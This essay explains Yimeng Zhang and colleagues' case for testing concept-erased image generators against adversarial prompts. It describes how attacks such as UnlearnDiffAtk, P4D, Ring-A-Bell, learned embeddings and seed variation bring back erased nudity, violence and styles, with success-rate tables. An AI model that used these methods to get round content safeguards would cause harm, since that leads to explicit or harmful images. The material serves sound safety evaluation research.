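# Yimeng Zhang's argument that safety unlearning must be judged against adversarial prompts

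## How a concept is erased from an image generator

Developers can alter a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, a painter's style or a kind of object. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) argued that the altered generator often looks safe on ordinary prompts but still produces the concept once someone searches for wording that brings it back. They argued that a claim of safety needs a worst-case test against prompts found by such a search, and they built one called UnlearnDiffAtk. Yimeng Zhang, the first author, completed a doctorate in computer science at Michigan State University under Sijia Liu in 2025 and is now an applied scientist at Amazon.

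This alteration is usually called concept erasure, and the result is an erased model. Zhang and colleagues also call it machine unlearning, a term from older research that tries to make a model behave as though it had never seen particular training examples. The analogy is loose. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out that a generator may have learned nudity or an artist's style from a large and unknown part of its training data, so nobody can list the examples to remove. The developer can instead change how the finished model behaves when a prompt calls for the concept.

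### From noise to picture

Most research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. It follows the design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This encoder normally comes from CLIP, a separate model trained to match pictures with captions. A second network, the noise predictor, generates the image in compressed form, which takes much less computation than working on every pixel. A decoder then expands the result to full size.

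To train the noise predictor, developers take a captioned image, compress it, add a random amount of noise and have the network guess what noise they added. The training loss is the average squared error of that guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $z$ is the compressed image, $c$ is the embedding of its caption, $t$ is the step, which sets the amount of noise, and $\epsilon$ is the noise, drawn from a normal distribution. The noisy version of $z$ is $z_t$. The network predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, where $\theta$ is its weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, steps and draws of noise.

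To generate an image, the model works in reverse, starting from pure noise. It predicts the noise, subtracts a little of it, and repeats, typically for around 50 steps, until a clean image remains. At every step, the prompt influences the prediction through the cross-attention layers, the parts of the noise predictor that take the prompt's embedding as input.

One refinement matters for what follows. At each step the model makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference between them:

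$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + \alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ is the prediction with an empty prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ is the prediction with the user's prompt, so the term in brackets is what the prompt adds. A scale $\alpha$ greater than 1 makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. This is called classifier-free guidance, and several erasure methods amount to running it in reverse.

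### Why developers turned to erasure

Stable Diffusion was trained on more than two billion English image-text pairs from the web. The makers of that dataset had flagged material that might be inappropriate, but Schramowski, Brack and colleagues note in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) that the developers of Stable Diffusion chose not to exclude it. The first release instead came with a safety checker, a classifier that inspects each finished image and withholds the explicit ones.

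A checker of this kind can protect a website if the operator wants it there. It does little for a model on a user's own computer, because the user can switch it off. Gandikota and colleagues cite an August 2022 tutorial on doing so in five seconds. Not all website operators wanted the checker. When Schramowski and colleagues tested the image service of Lexica, a prompt-sharing site, with examples that the checker was known to withhold, the site produced them, apparently without restriction.

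The other remedy is to clean the data and train again. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2, which its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes as trained from scratch on web images filtered to remove explicit pornography. Gandikota and colleagues say that training version 2.0 took 150,000 hours of processor time, though they cite the model card of version 1.4 for the figure. The gain was modest. On the same 4,703 test prompts, version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and version 2.0 produced 417, and users complained that the filtering had hurt image quality. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) observe in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* that filters for training data also miss a good deal. A developer who discovers a new problem after training has to repeat the whole run.

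Erasure was expected to avoid both difficulties. It takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for retraining, and most versions change the model's weights, so there is no separate filter to remove.

### Three families of method

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort the methods by how they make the change.

Fine-tuning is a short round of further training. Generally, the developer adjusts the weights until the model's noise prediction for the unwanted concept matches the original model's prediction for something harmless, so that "Van Gogh", for example, comes to mean only "artist". Kumari and colleagues (2023) did roughly this in *Ablating Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models*, mapping a concept onto a broader category. Most such methods alter the noise predictor, but a developer can fine-tune the text encoder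 instead, as the Michigan State group later did with its own defence, AdvUnlearn. This is useful because the altered encoder also works in other generators built around the original encoder.

Closed-form editing dispenses with training. The matrices through which the cross-attention layers read the embedding are a small and well-understood part of the network, and the developer can write the desired change to them as a least-squares problem:

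$$\min_W \|W c_{\text{erase}} - W_0\, c_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

$W_0$ is the original matrix and $W$ the edited one, while $c_{\text{erase}}$ and $c_{\text{target}}$ are the embeddings of the unwanted concept and its replacement. Extra terms preserve the matrix's effect on other concepts. A problem of this form has an exact solution that a computer can calculate directly. The best-known example is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which shares several authors with ESD. Kim and Qi report that later methods in this family handle a hundred concepts at once, and that one handles more than a thousand edits.

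The last family of methods steers the model while it generates, without changing its weights. At each step, Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third noise prediction conditioned on a written list of unwanted content, and uses it to steer the image away from that content wherever the prompt seems to be leading there. At its strongest setting, the method cut the share of inappropriate images on their test prompts from 39% to 9%. Their detectors have a false alarm rate of about 9%, so the true share may be smaller. But a user who has the weights can remove the steering as easily as the safety checker. Zhang and colleagues still include the method among their erased models, as a weaker kind.

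### Erased Stable Diffusion, step by step

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, belongs to the fine-tuning family and became a standard point of comparison. It needs no images, only the name of the concept. The aim is a new model, with weights $\theta$, that makes an image $x$ less likely the more the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, would associate it with the concept $c$:

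$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a diffusion model, but its noise predictions stand in for the slopes of their logarithms, and on the logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction. Bayes' rule then gives a target for the new model's prediction:

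$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon^{*}_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(\epsilon^{*}_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon^{*}_{\text{empty}})$$

The stars mark predictions of the original model, and the prompt is now the concept's name. As in classifier-free guidance, the bracket is what the prompt adds to the prediction, but here it is subtracted. With $\eta = 1$, the new model learns to respond to the words "Van Gogh" by moving its prediction as far as the original model would have, but in the opposite direction.

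The developer makes two copies of the generator and freezes one. The other copy produces a partly denoised image from the concept's name. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and the developer combines the two predictions into the target above. The developer then adjusts the trainable copy to bring its own prediction slightly closer to the target. Repeating this cycle a thousand times takes very little computation compared with the original training.

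Which weights to train depends on the concept. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers, which ties the erasure to the words of the prompt. This suits a named artist, because Van Gogh's style disappears when the prompt mentions him, while other painters' styles stay mostly intact. It would be too narrow for nudity, which generators also produce for prompts that never mention it. For nudity, the ESD-u variant trains every layer except cross-attention, so the erasure affects prompts in general.

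It spreads to unrelated pictures too. The authors erased nudity at three strengths and measured what happened to images of ten ordinary objects:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on object images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The last few points of erasure are expensive, and even the strongest setting leaves some nudity on ordinary prompts.

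The only wording ESD uses in training is the concept's own name. This matters for Zhang's argument because the erased model's response to a synonym, a paraphrase or a string of odd words depends on the weights those inputs happen to share with the name. *CRCE* (2025), which proposes an alternative, identifies ESD's key limitation as its failure to account for other concepts, related or unrelated. According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), ESD also does not work on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoising schedule disrupts the predictable path that ESD relies on.

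### The first tests, and a claim of permanence

I2P, short for inappropriate image prompts, became the standard test for nudity and other offensive content. Schramowski and colleagues released it with Safe Latent Diffusion. They searched Lexica for 26 keywords under seven headings (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images, illegal activity) and kept the user-written prompts behind the top results, 4,703 after removing duplicates. Only 1.5% of the prompts have toxic wording, yet Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated inappropriate images from them 39% of the time. I2P is therefore a harder test than typing in the forbidden word, and a blocklist of words would fail it.

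Researchers use detectors to avoid inspecting thousands of such images by hand. NudeNet finds exposed body parts, and a second classifier, Q16, covers violence and other disturbing content. The counts depend heavily on how researchers set up the detectors. Using NudeNet with the same prompts and generator, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts, while Pham and colleagues counted 382. Raw counts are therefore comparable within one paper but may not be between papers.

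ESD did well on the first of those measures, reducing the 796 images to 134, compared with 417 for the model retrained on filtered data. Results for objects were more mixed. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time, and an image classifier's average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. French horns almost disappeared, but accuracy on churches was still 54.2% because the method had removed the crosses and left the buildings. Accuracy on the classes that should have been unaffected also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. For artistic style, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture came from a given artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, the original generator's imitations 3.21 and the edited model's attempts 1.12.

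An erased model also has to remain useful, which researchers check with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its prompt, and higher is better. After ESD erased nudity at the weakest setting, FID improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68, and the CLIP score barely changed, from 0.1592 to 0.1585. The authors suggest that FID improved because COCO contains no nudity. That is also a reason not to rely on these two scores alone, since the same setting reduced accuracy on object images by 7%.

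The abstract of the ESD paper says that the method removes concepts "permanently", so that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". That sentence remained in the version published at a leading computer vision conference in October 2023. The paper's introduction makes the weaker claim that users cannot "easily" circumvent the erasure, and the project page likewise calls it "not easy to circumvent".

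The reasoning behind the claim is sound but incomplete. A user can remove safety checkers and steering because they are separate pieces, which altered weights are not. But a user who holds the weights can train them further, and Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, found that this largely undoes leading erasure methods. A user can also try a different prompt without changing the weights. The ESD experiments on nudity, objects and style all used prompts written by people who were not trying to defeat the erasure.

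## The case for testing erased models against adversarial prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when somebody does try. They posted the study in October 2023 and published it at ECCV, a leading computer vision conference, in 2024. They never list their premises, but the argument needs four:

1. A safety claim about an erased model covers every prompt: the model will not produce the concept, whatever the user types.
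2. Some users will look for wording that brings the concept back.
3. A fixed list of ordinary prompts gives an estimate of how often the model fails on average. It sets no limit on how often the model fails when someone chooses the prompts to defeat it.
4. Erasure methods are approximations, and none comes with a proof that the concept is gone.

So anyone who makes the claim has to search for prompts that refute it. One such prompt is enough, because the claim is about every prompt.

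The premise about users needs little defence, since a working prompt is even easier to share than a tutorial on switching off the safety checker. On the lack of proof, Zhang and colleagues call existing methods "heuristic-based and approximative". This is a fair description of ESD, since it trains on only the concept's name.

### Average and worst-case failure

Let $f(p)$ be 1 if a detector finds the erased concept in the image that the model makes from prompt $p$, and 0 if it does not. Each prompt keeps the same starting noise throughout. For a list of $n$ prompts, average failure is

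$$F_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(p_i)$$

Worst-case failure allows someone to alter each prompt first:

$$F_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{p' \in A(p_i)} f(p')$$

Here $A(p_i)$ is the set of permitted versions of prompt $p_i$, including the unaltered one. Worst-case failure can therefore never be lower than average failure, but it can be much higher. If a model passed all 142 nudity prompts in the study, that would be good evidence that it fails on fewer than about 2% of prompts from the same source, but very little evidence about how it handles prompts that someone picked to make it fail.

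Nobody can calculate the worst case exactly, because there are too many possible prompts to test. CLIP's text encoder divides a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens gives more than 100 trillion ways to add just three. A search can look for a damaging version of a prompt without testing them all. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts for which the search succeeds. The pre-attack rate, which equals $F_{\text{avg}}$, is the part of the ASR that comes from the original prompts alone. The ASR lies between $F_{\text{avg}}$ and $F_{\text{worst}}$, since a search can miss a prompt that works.

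Zhang and colleagues took the idea from research on image classifiers, and credit Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) and Carlini and Wagner (2017). Researchers had found that a classifier with high average accuracy can mislabel a picture after pixel changes that a person would hardly notice, so they began to measure accuracy under the worst change within a set limit. An attack on an erased model adds words to the prompt instead of changing pixels, and it succeeds if the model produces an image of the erased concept. The parallel is imperfect because a few extra words can change what a prompt describes, while a photograph of a dog with slightly different pixels still shows a dog.

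### How the study worked

The study covered five erasure methods, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, Kumari and colleagues' concept ablation, Safe Latent Diffusion at its most aggressive setting, and Forget-Me-Not, which fine-tunes the model so that its cross-attention layers respond less to the concept. Zhang and colleagues tested each method only on the kinds of erasure it was designed for. They left UCE out of the nudity test because they could not reproduce its published results.

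For offensive content, Zhang and colleagues used 142 I2P prompts for nudity, 756 for violence and 727 for illegal activity. For style, they used 50 prompts for paintings in the manner of Van Gogh. For objects, they used 50 prompts generated with GPT-4 for each of four classes: churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench (a freshwater fish). They checked that the original generator produced the concept when prompted. They used NudeNet and Q16 to classify the offensive images, and other classifiers for the styles and objects.

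The attacker in this study has full (white-box) access to the erased model's parameters and may add a few tokens to each prompt. The starting noise and guidance scale stay unchanged. The attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, uses the erased model's noise predictions to measure how well a candidate prompt fits a picture of the erased concept. It took about a quarter less computing time than P4D, the comparison method, and had similar success rates.

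### What the search found

The table gives the pre-attack rate and the ASR for the two methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on everything.

| Erased concept | ESD, before | ESD, after | Forget-Me-Not, before | Forget-Me-Not, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20.4% | 76.1% | 88.0% | 97.9% |
| Violence | 27.1% | 80.8% | 43.4% | 84.1% |
| Illegal activity | 31.0% | 85.0% | 32.8% | 86.7% |
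| Van Gogh (top-1) | 2% | 32% | 10% | 56% |
| Van Gogh (top-3) | 16% | 76% | 32% | 90% |
| Church | 14% | 60% | 52% | 96% |
| Parachute | 4% | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| Tench | 2% | 36% | 42% | 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 24% | 40% | 98% |

The samples for style and objects are small. On Van Gogh, ESD's failure rate rose from 2% to 32%, or from 1 image to 16 out of 50, and the 32% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The nudity result is firmer. ESD failed on 29 of the 142 prompts before the search and on 108 after it, so the search caused failures on 79 of the 113 prompts that ESD had initially passed.

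The two Van Gogh rows use different criteria for success. The classifier chooses among 129 styles. A top-1 success requires Van Gogh to be its best guess, and a top-3 success requires Van Gogh to be among its best three. After looking at the images, Zhang and colleagues thought the top-1 rule might be too strict, and they were probably right. Yihua Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a similar classifier on the same collection of paintings for *UnlearnCanvas*, a later paper from the same group, and found that it named the correct style for only 56.7% of generated pictures. The top-1 figure therefore probably misses some images that are in Van Gogh's style, while the top-3 figure may include some that are not.

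One control in the appendix deserves more attention than the main text gives it. Zhang and colleagues added random text to the prompts, with as many tries per prompt as the search had steps. Against ESD on nudity, this succeeded 57.75% of the time, compared with 76.05% for the search. About two thirds of the rise from 20% therefore required only repeated tries, without any knowledge of the model's parameters. This suggests that ESD is more fragile than the headline figure implies, and that the search is less essential.

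### Failures that needed no search

Zhang and colleagues write that they first confirmed that the erased models could not produce the unwanted images from the original prompts, but their own results contradict this. Forget-Me-Not produced nudity from 88% of the unaltered prompts. UCE produced images classified top-1 as Van Gogh from 62% of the style prompts (31 of 50), before the adversarial prompt search raised the figure to 94%. Ordinary prompts were enough to reveal these failures without adversarial testing.

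The ASR alone doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the attack. On nudity, Forget-Me-Not's ASR was 97.9% and ESD's was 76.1%, but the search added only 14 failures for Forget-Me-Not and 79 for ESD. Forget-Me-Not had hardly erased nudity at all, whereas ESD's erasure mostly held until the search found adversarial prompts.

The pre-attack rate also weakens one piece of evidence that adversarial prompts transfer between models. Zhang and colleagues took the prompts they had found against ESD and tried them on the Forget-Me-Not version of the same generator, which produced nudity 81.7% of the time. That model produces nudity more often on the unaltered prompts.

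### Objections to the premises

A developer may have promised only that people who ask for something innocent will not get a naked figure by accident, not that the model would resist determined users. Average failure on realistic prompts is the right measure of that promise, and a search for damaging prompts is mostly irrelevant to it. This position is reasonable, but the developer has to state the promise in those terms. The ESD paper's claim of permanence went much further. The narrower promise also needs its own evidence, because ESD still produced nudity from a fifth of the user-written prompts in the study, without any search for damaging ones.

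Another objection is that the white-box attacker is unrealistic. Someone who holds the weights of an erased model doesn't need an adversarial prompt, because they can largely undo the erasure with further training or, more easily, download the original Stable Diffusion. People who use the model through a website cannot run a white-box search, because they have no access to the parameters. *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on complete image-generation systems, similarly describes direct attacks on models as "nearly impossible" in practice.

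The test is better understood as an audit, though both points describe attackers fairly. An auditor wants to know whether damaging prompts exist, and full access to the model is an efficient way to find out. Once someone has written down such a prompt, anyone can type it, including a website user.

This kind of audit does not measure how soon an ordinary user would find a damaging prompt. For ESD, the random-text result suggests that it would not take long, and other researchers have found such prompts without white-box access, using a method called Ring-A-Bell. However, each success in the study used a particular prompt with a particular starting noise, and a website may not let users choose the noise.

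### The starting noise

Even when the prompt stays the same, a generator produces a different picture on each run because it starts from fresh random noise. Benchmarks often fix the noise with a number called a seed so that other researchers can repeat the test.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, generated one image from each of 200 nudity prompts with the benchmark's fixed seed, then 20 more with random seeds. For the prompts that seemed safe with the fixed seed, 1% to 55% of the random-seed images contained nudity, depending on the erasure method. The figure for ESD was 7%.

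The 55% figure is for Forget-Me-Not, which had failed on 152 of the 200 prompts even with the fixed seed, so it had erased little to begin with. ESD, the more instructive case, had nearly the same overall failure rate with one seed (14.0%) as with 20 (12.75%). One seed was therefore enough to estimate the average, but not to show that any particular prompt was safe. If the failures were spread evenly over the prompts that ESD had passed, about three quarters of those prompts would fail at least once in 20 tries. The share would be much lower if a few prompts accounted for most of the failures.

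This can happen without an attacker, because a user who asks for another picture usually gets a new seed. Zhang and colleagues had tried random seeds themselves and reported 14.01% for ESD on nudity, below the 20.42% for the original seeds. Because their figure is an average over draws, not the share of prompts that failed at least once, it understates what a persistent user would see.

In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) trained five erasure methods against unfavourable starting noise, this time on a faster version of Stable Diffusion. The fixed-seed test and the 20-seed test disagreed about whether two of the methods had improved:

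| Method | Failures with one fixed seed (200 images) | Failures with 20 seeds (4,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| AGE | 13 → 15 | 374 → 308 |
| EAP | 12 → 14 | 297 → 168 |

A difference of two images could easily be chance, so the larger sample is more reliable. The same team wrote both papers, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

### Uptake

Zhang's group turned the study into a public leaderboard, Intel's *UnlearnDiffAtk-Benchmark*, which dates from June 2024 and is hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Several of the study's authors worked at Intel. The leaderboard covers twelve methods and six erasure tasks, and lists the rates before and after the attack alongside FID and CLIP score. Its "Post-ASR" column gives the total rate after the attack, which is the paper's ASR.

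The nudity results on the leaderboard perhaps illustrate the argument best. On unaltered prompts, two later methods, RECE and MACE, seem clearly better than ESD, with failure rates of 13.4% and 9.1%, compared with 20.4% for ESD. After the search for adversarial prompts, the rates are 75.4% for RECE, 74.6% for MACE and 76.1% for ESD, so the newer methods are hardly any better at resisting such prompts. These comparisons also need to take utility scores into account. EraseDiff fails on only 2.1% of prompts after the search, but its FID is 233, compared with 16.9 for MACE, so it has badly damaged the model's ability to make normal pictures.

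Yihua Zhang and colleagues, with Yimeng Zhang as third author, built the UnlearnCanvas dataset because style detectors were unreliable. They rendered 400 photographs of 20 kinds of object in 60 artistic styles, so every picture has a known style and a known object. A classifier trained on these pictures recognised the style of generated images 98% of the time. The group then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the pictures and applied nine erasure methods to it.

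On ordinary prompts, UCE removed the target style from 98.4% of images. Its failure rate on Van Gogh in the earlier study was 62%, which shows how strongly these figures depend on the set-up. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, all nine methods fell below 60%, and UCE fell below 50%. Yihua Zhang and colleagues also found that erasure can fail without an adversary. When they erased six styles one after another, later erasures partly brought back styles that earlier ones had removed.

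Other researchers also use worst-case testing. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covers 33 concepts, and its six dimensions include resistance to attack and prompts in other languages. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues at Imperial College London (2026) released *eval-unlearn*, a software library that tests twelve erasure methods on nine measures. Its four standard categories are adversarial robustness, erasure on ordinary prompts, image quality and the retention of other concepts.

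However, the library uses Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D rather than Zhang's attacks. In an early version of the *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, which did not yet include P4D, ESD had no failures under either of the other two attacks. But its FID of 242 was the worst of the twelve methods, while seven of the others were below 135. Damage to the model may explain ESD's perfect score as much as thorough erasure does.

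## Three parallel critiques and what each attacker can do

Three other papers reached similar results between August and October 2023. Pham and colleagues, mostly at New York University, posted theirs first. September brought P4D, a test that Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Prompting4Debugging*. In October, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) followed with *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*

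P4D and Ring-A-Bell are not fully independent. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research co-wrote both, and their lead authors worked at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. Hsu and colleagues describe P4D as a special case of a white-box attack they derive.

None of the three papers lets the attacker alter the erased model's weights. They differ in what the attacker has to work with:

| Paper | What the attacker has | What the attacker may change | Main conclusion |
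|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | The erased model's weights, knowledge of the erasure method, pictures of the concept | The embedding that stands for one word | Erasure acts like a filter on inputs |
| Chin and colleagues (P4D) | The weights of the erased model and of the original | The words of the prompt | Tests on ordinary prompts give a false sense of safety |
| Hsu and colleagues (Ring-A-Bell) | A standard text encoder, but not the tested model | The words of the prompt | An attacker can prepare damaging prompts in advance |

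### A learned embedding in place of a word

A text encoder first replaces each token of the prompt with a list of numbers from a fixed table. Pham and colleagues fit a new list to a few pictures of the erased concept and put it where the concept's name would go. Nobody can type this learned embedding into a prompt box, but people who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers often load learned embeddings, for instance to put their own dog in a picture.

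The study covered seven erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and Safe Latent Diffusion. When the prompt named the erased object, a classifier recognised it in 9.89% of the images, averaged over the methods. This rose to 57.94% with the learned embedding, compared with 77.9% for the unerased model. For two erased celebrities, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the paper reports a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, although its figures for the individual methods average 65.6%. Fifty people also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture matched an artist's style, and the average rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

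Forget-Me-Not resisted the attack, producing almost no churches, spaniels or chain saws even with the learned embedding. Pham and colleagues note that models which resist the attack can also make poor pictures from unrelated prompts, so resistance may be a sign of damage. Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting was the hardest method to defeat, but it could change the content of a picture entirely.

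Other results look too good, with raters giving the attack's pictures higher scores than the unerased model's own imitations. On nudity, the attack raised the average count of exposed body parts from 26 to 171, while the unerased model, without the embedding, reached only 100. Many of the benchmark's prompts don't mention nudity, and an embedding fitted to pictures of it makes the request much more direct. The rise therefore reflects both the failure of the erasure and the change in the prompts.

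The paper argues that erasure works as "input filtering". The model stops responding to the concept's name and to similar prompts, but other inputs can still make it draw the concept. As further evidence, the paper shows that embeddings fitted to an erased model also work in the original one. That fits the input-filtering explanation, but it would also happen if the embeddings described the concept well enough for either model to draw it.

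### Real words, with and without the model

P4D searches for words that make the erased model's noise predictions resemble the original model's predictions for the concept. Chin and colleagues started only from prompts that the erased model had passed and the original model had failed, judging each prompt on three images. For ESD on nudity, that left 361 of 854 prompts. One version of the search made ESD fail on 50.65% of them, another made it fail on 47.19%, and at least one of the two succeeded on 66.58%. These figures are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' ASR, which includes prompts that the erased model had failed before any search.

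The abstract says that around half of the "safe" prompts can be altered to make the safeguard fail. That is accurate for ESD. Against the other three safeguards, a single version of the search succeeded on 20% to 39% of the nudity prompts, and only the combined figures, 41% to 55%, are close to half. Even without a search, shuffling the words of a prompt made ESD fail on 11% of the prompts it had passed.

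Some prompts found with white-box access also worked on commercial services. When Chin and colleagues tried prompts that had defeated all four safeguards, Midjourney failed on 30.7% of them and DALL·E 3 on 8.8%.

Ring-A-Bell needs no access to the tested model, even during the search. It uses a text encoder to find wording whose embedding carries the concept. On 95 nudity prompts, ESD's failure rate rose from 12.63% to 35.79%, or to 55.79% when one success in three attempts was enough to count.

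Part of this rise occurred because the new prompts were more explicit, which also raised the unerased model's rate from 52.63% to 93.68%. If ESD had kept blocking the same proportion of nudity as before, its rate would have risen to about 22%. By that rough calculation, a little over half of the single-attempt increase came from weaker erasure and the rest from the more explicit prompts.

Hsu and colleagues also switched on Stable Diffusion's safety checker behind the erased model. The checker cut ESD's single-attempt rate on nudity from 35.79% to 9.47%, but only from 54.0% to 49.2% on violence. An operator who controls the service can therefore gain a good deal by combining erasure with a filter, at least for content the filter detects well.

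### Recovering a concept or supplying it

A tester can show that an erased model is unsafe from its output alone. If the model produces nudity from an input that users could give it, it is unsafe regardless of how it produced the image. Zhang and colleagues' case for worst-case testing requires only this evidence.

To show that erasure never removed the concept, the tester has to rule out that the input supplied what was missing. A generator that had lost everything specific to Van Gogh might still paint thick, swirling brushstrokes in blue and yellow if a prompt described them. The stronger claim, that the concept was never removed, is nevertheless common. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026), for example, summarises recent analyses as showing that erased concepts are "often suppressed, not removed".

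Pham and colleagues saw the problem and ran two controls to test whether a learned embedding can give a model a concept it never learned. In the first, they fitted embeddings for four film characters. A search of the kind of web data used to train Stable Diffusion found many examples of Sonic and Miles Morales, but few or none of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. The method worked much worse for the rare characters. In the second, they trained one small generator on all ten handwritten digits and another on every digit except zero. The learned embedding for zero worked worse in the generator trained without zeros.

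The digit experiment is cleaner because its training data was controlled, so it was clear exactly what the model had not seen. Both results suggest that a learned embedding mostly draws on what a model already has, which is plausible because an embedding of a few hundred numbers cannot hold much of a picture. But the paper shows only sample images, without measurements, and producing a missing concept less well is different from being unable to produce it. Digits are also not much like nudity, which a large generator might assemble from what it has learned about skin, bodies and statues. The ideal control would be a full-sized generator trained without the concept, but that would be very expensive to train.

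### Avoiding a concept and losing it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) state the dispute more clearly in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They distinguish avoidance, where a model can still draw a concept but has learned not to when a prompt calls for it, from destruction, where the concept has become unlikely whatever the input. The team includes Pham, as well as Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who co-wrote the ESD paper.

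They applied seven erasure methods to ten objects and three painting styles, and tested the results in four ways:

- They searched for damaging inputs, using learned embeddings and UnlearnDiffAtk.
- They gave the erased model visual context, either a picture with a gap to fill or an image that the original model had started.
- They added extra noise during generation, so that the model would explore more possible images, and kept the best match from several runs.
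- They tracked what the model drew in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Image started by original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
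| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

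UCE and both versions of ESD fit avoidance. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the concept unlikely, comes closest to destruction. As its erasure grew stronger, the model also produced one consistent substitute for the concept, while ESD's substitutes varied. Lu and colleagues expected this difference but acknowledge that avoidance can produce consistent substitutes too.

RECE is the most instructive case for Zhang's argument. UnlearnDiffAtk brought the erased concept back in only 7.2% of images, but a learned embedding brought it back in 58.2%. Resistance to adversarial prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a concept.

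The partly denoised images help show whether the erased concept came from the input or the model. The original model had completed five of the 50 denoising steps, so the input may already have contained part of the concept. But the gradient-ascent model turned only 1.1% of these images into the erased concept, compared with 42.7% for UCE, so the input alone was not enough and the UCE model must have contributed something. Having the models fill in missing parts of an image was less informative, because the classifier assessed the whole image, including the part the testers had left visible.

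The three methods that resisted best also did worst on unrelated concepts, so general damage to the model may explain part of their resistance. The categories are also not absolute. A model edited with Task Vector resisted learned embeddings but still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. None of the 13 concepts was nudity or violence, so the results may not apply to the cases that matter most for safety.

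### Inputs other than text

*M-ErasureBench*, which Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) released in December 2025, compares three kinds of input on the same erased models. They erased ten everyday classes, from airplanes to trucks, using ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains the model against adversarial prompts. The figures give the share of images in which a detector found the erased object:

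| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding fitted to the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding fitted to the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise derived with the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise derived with the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

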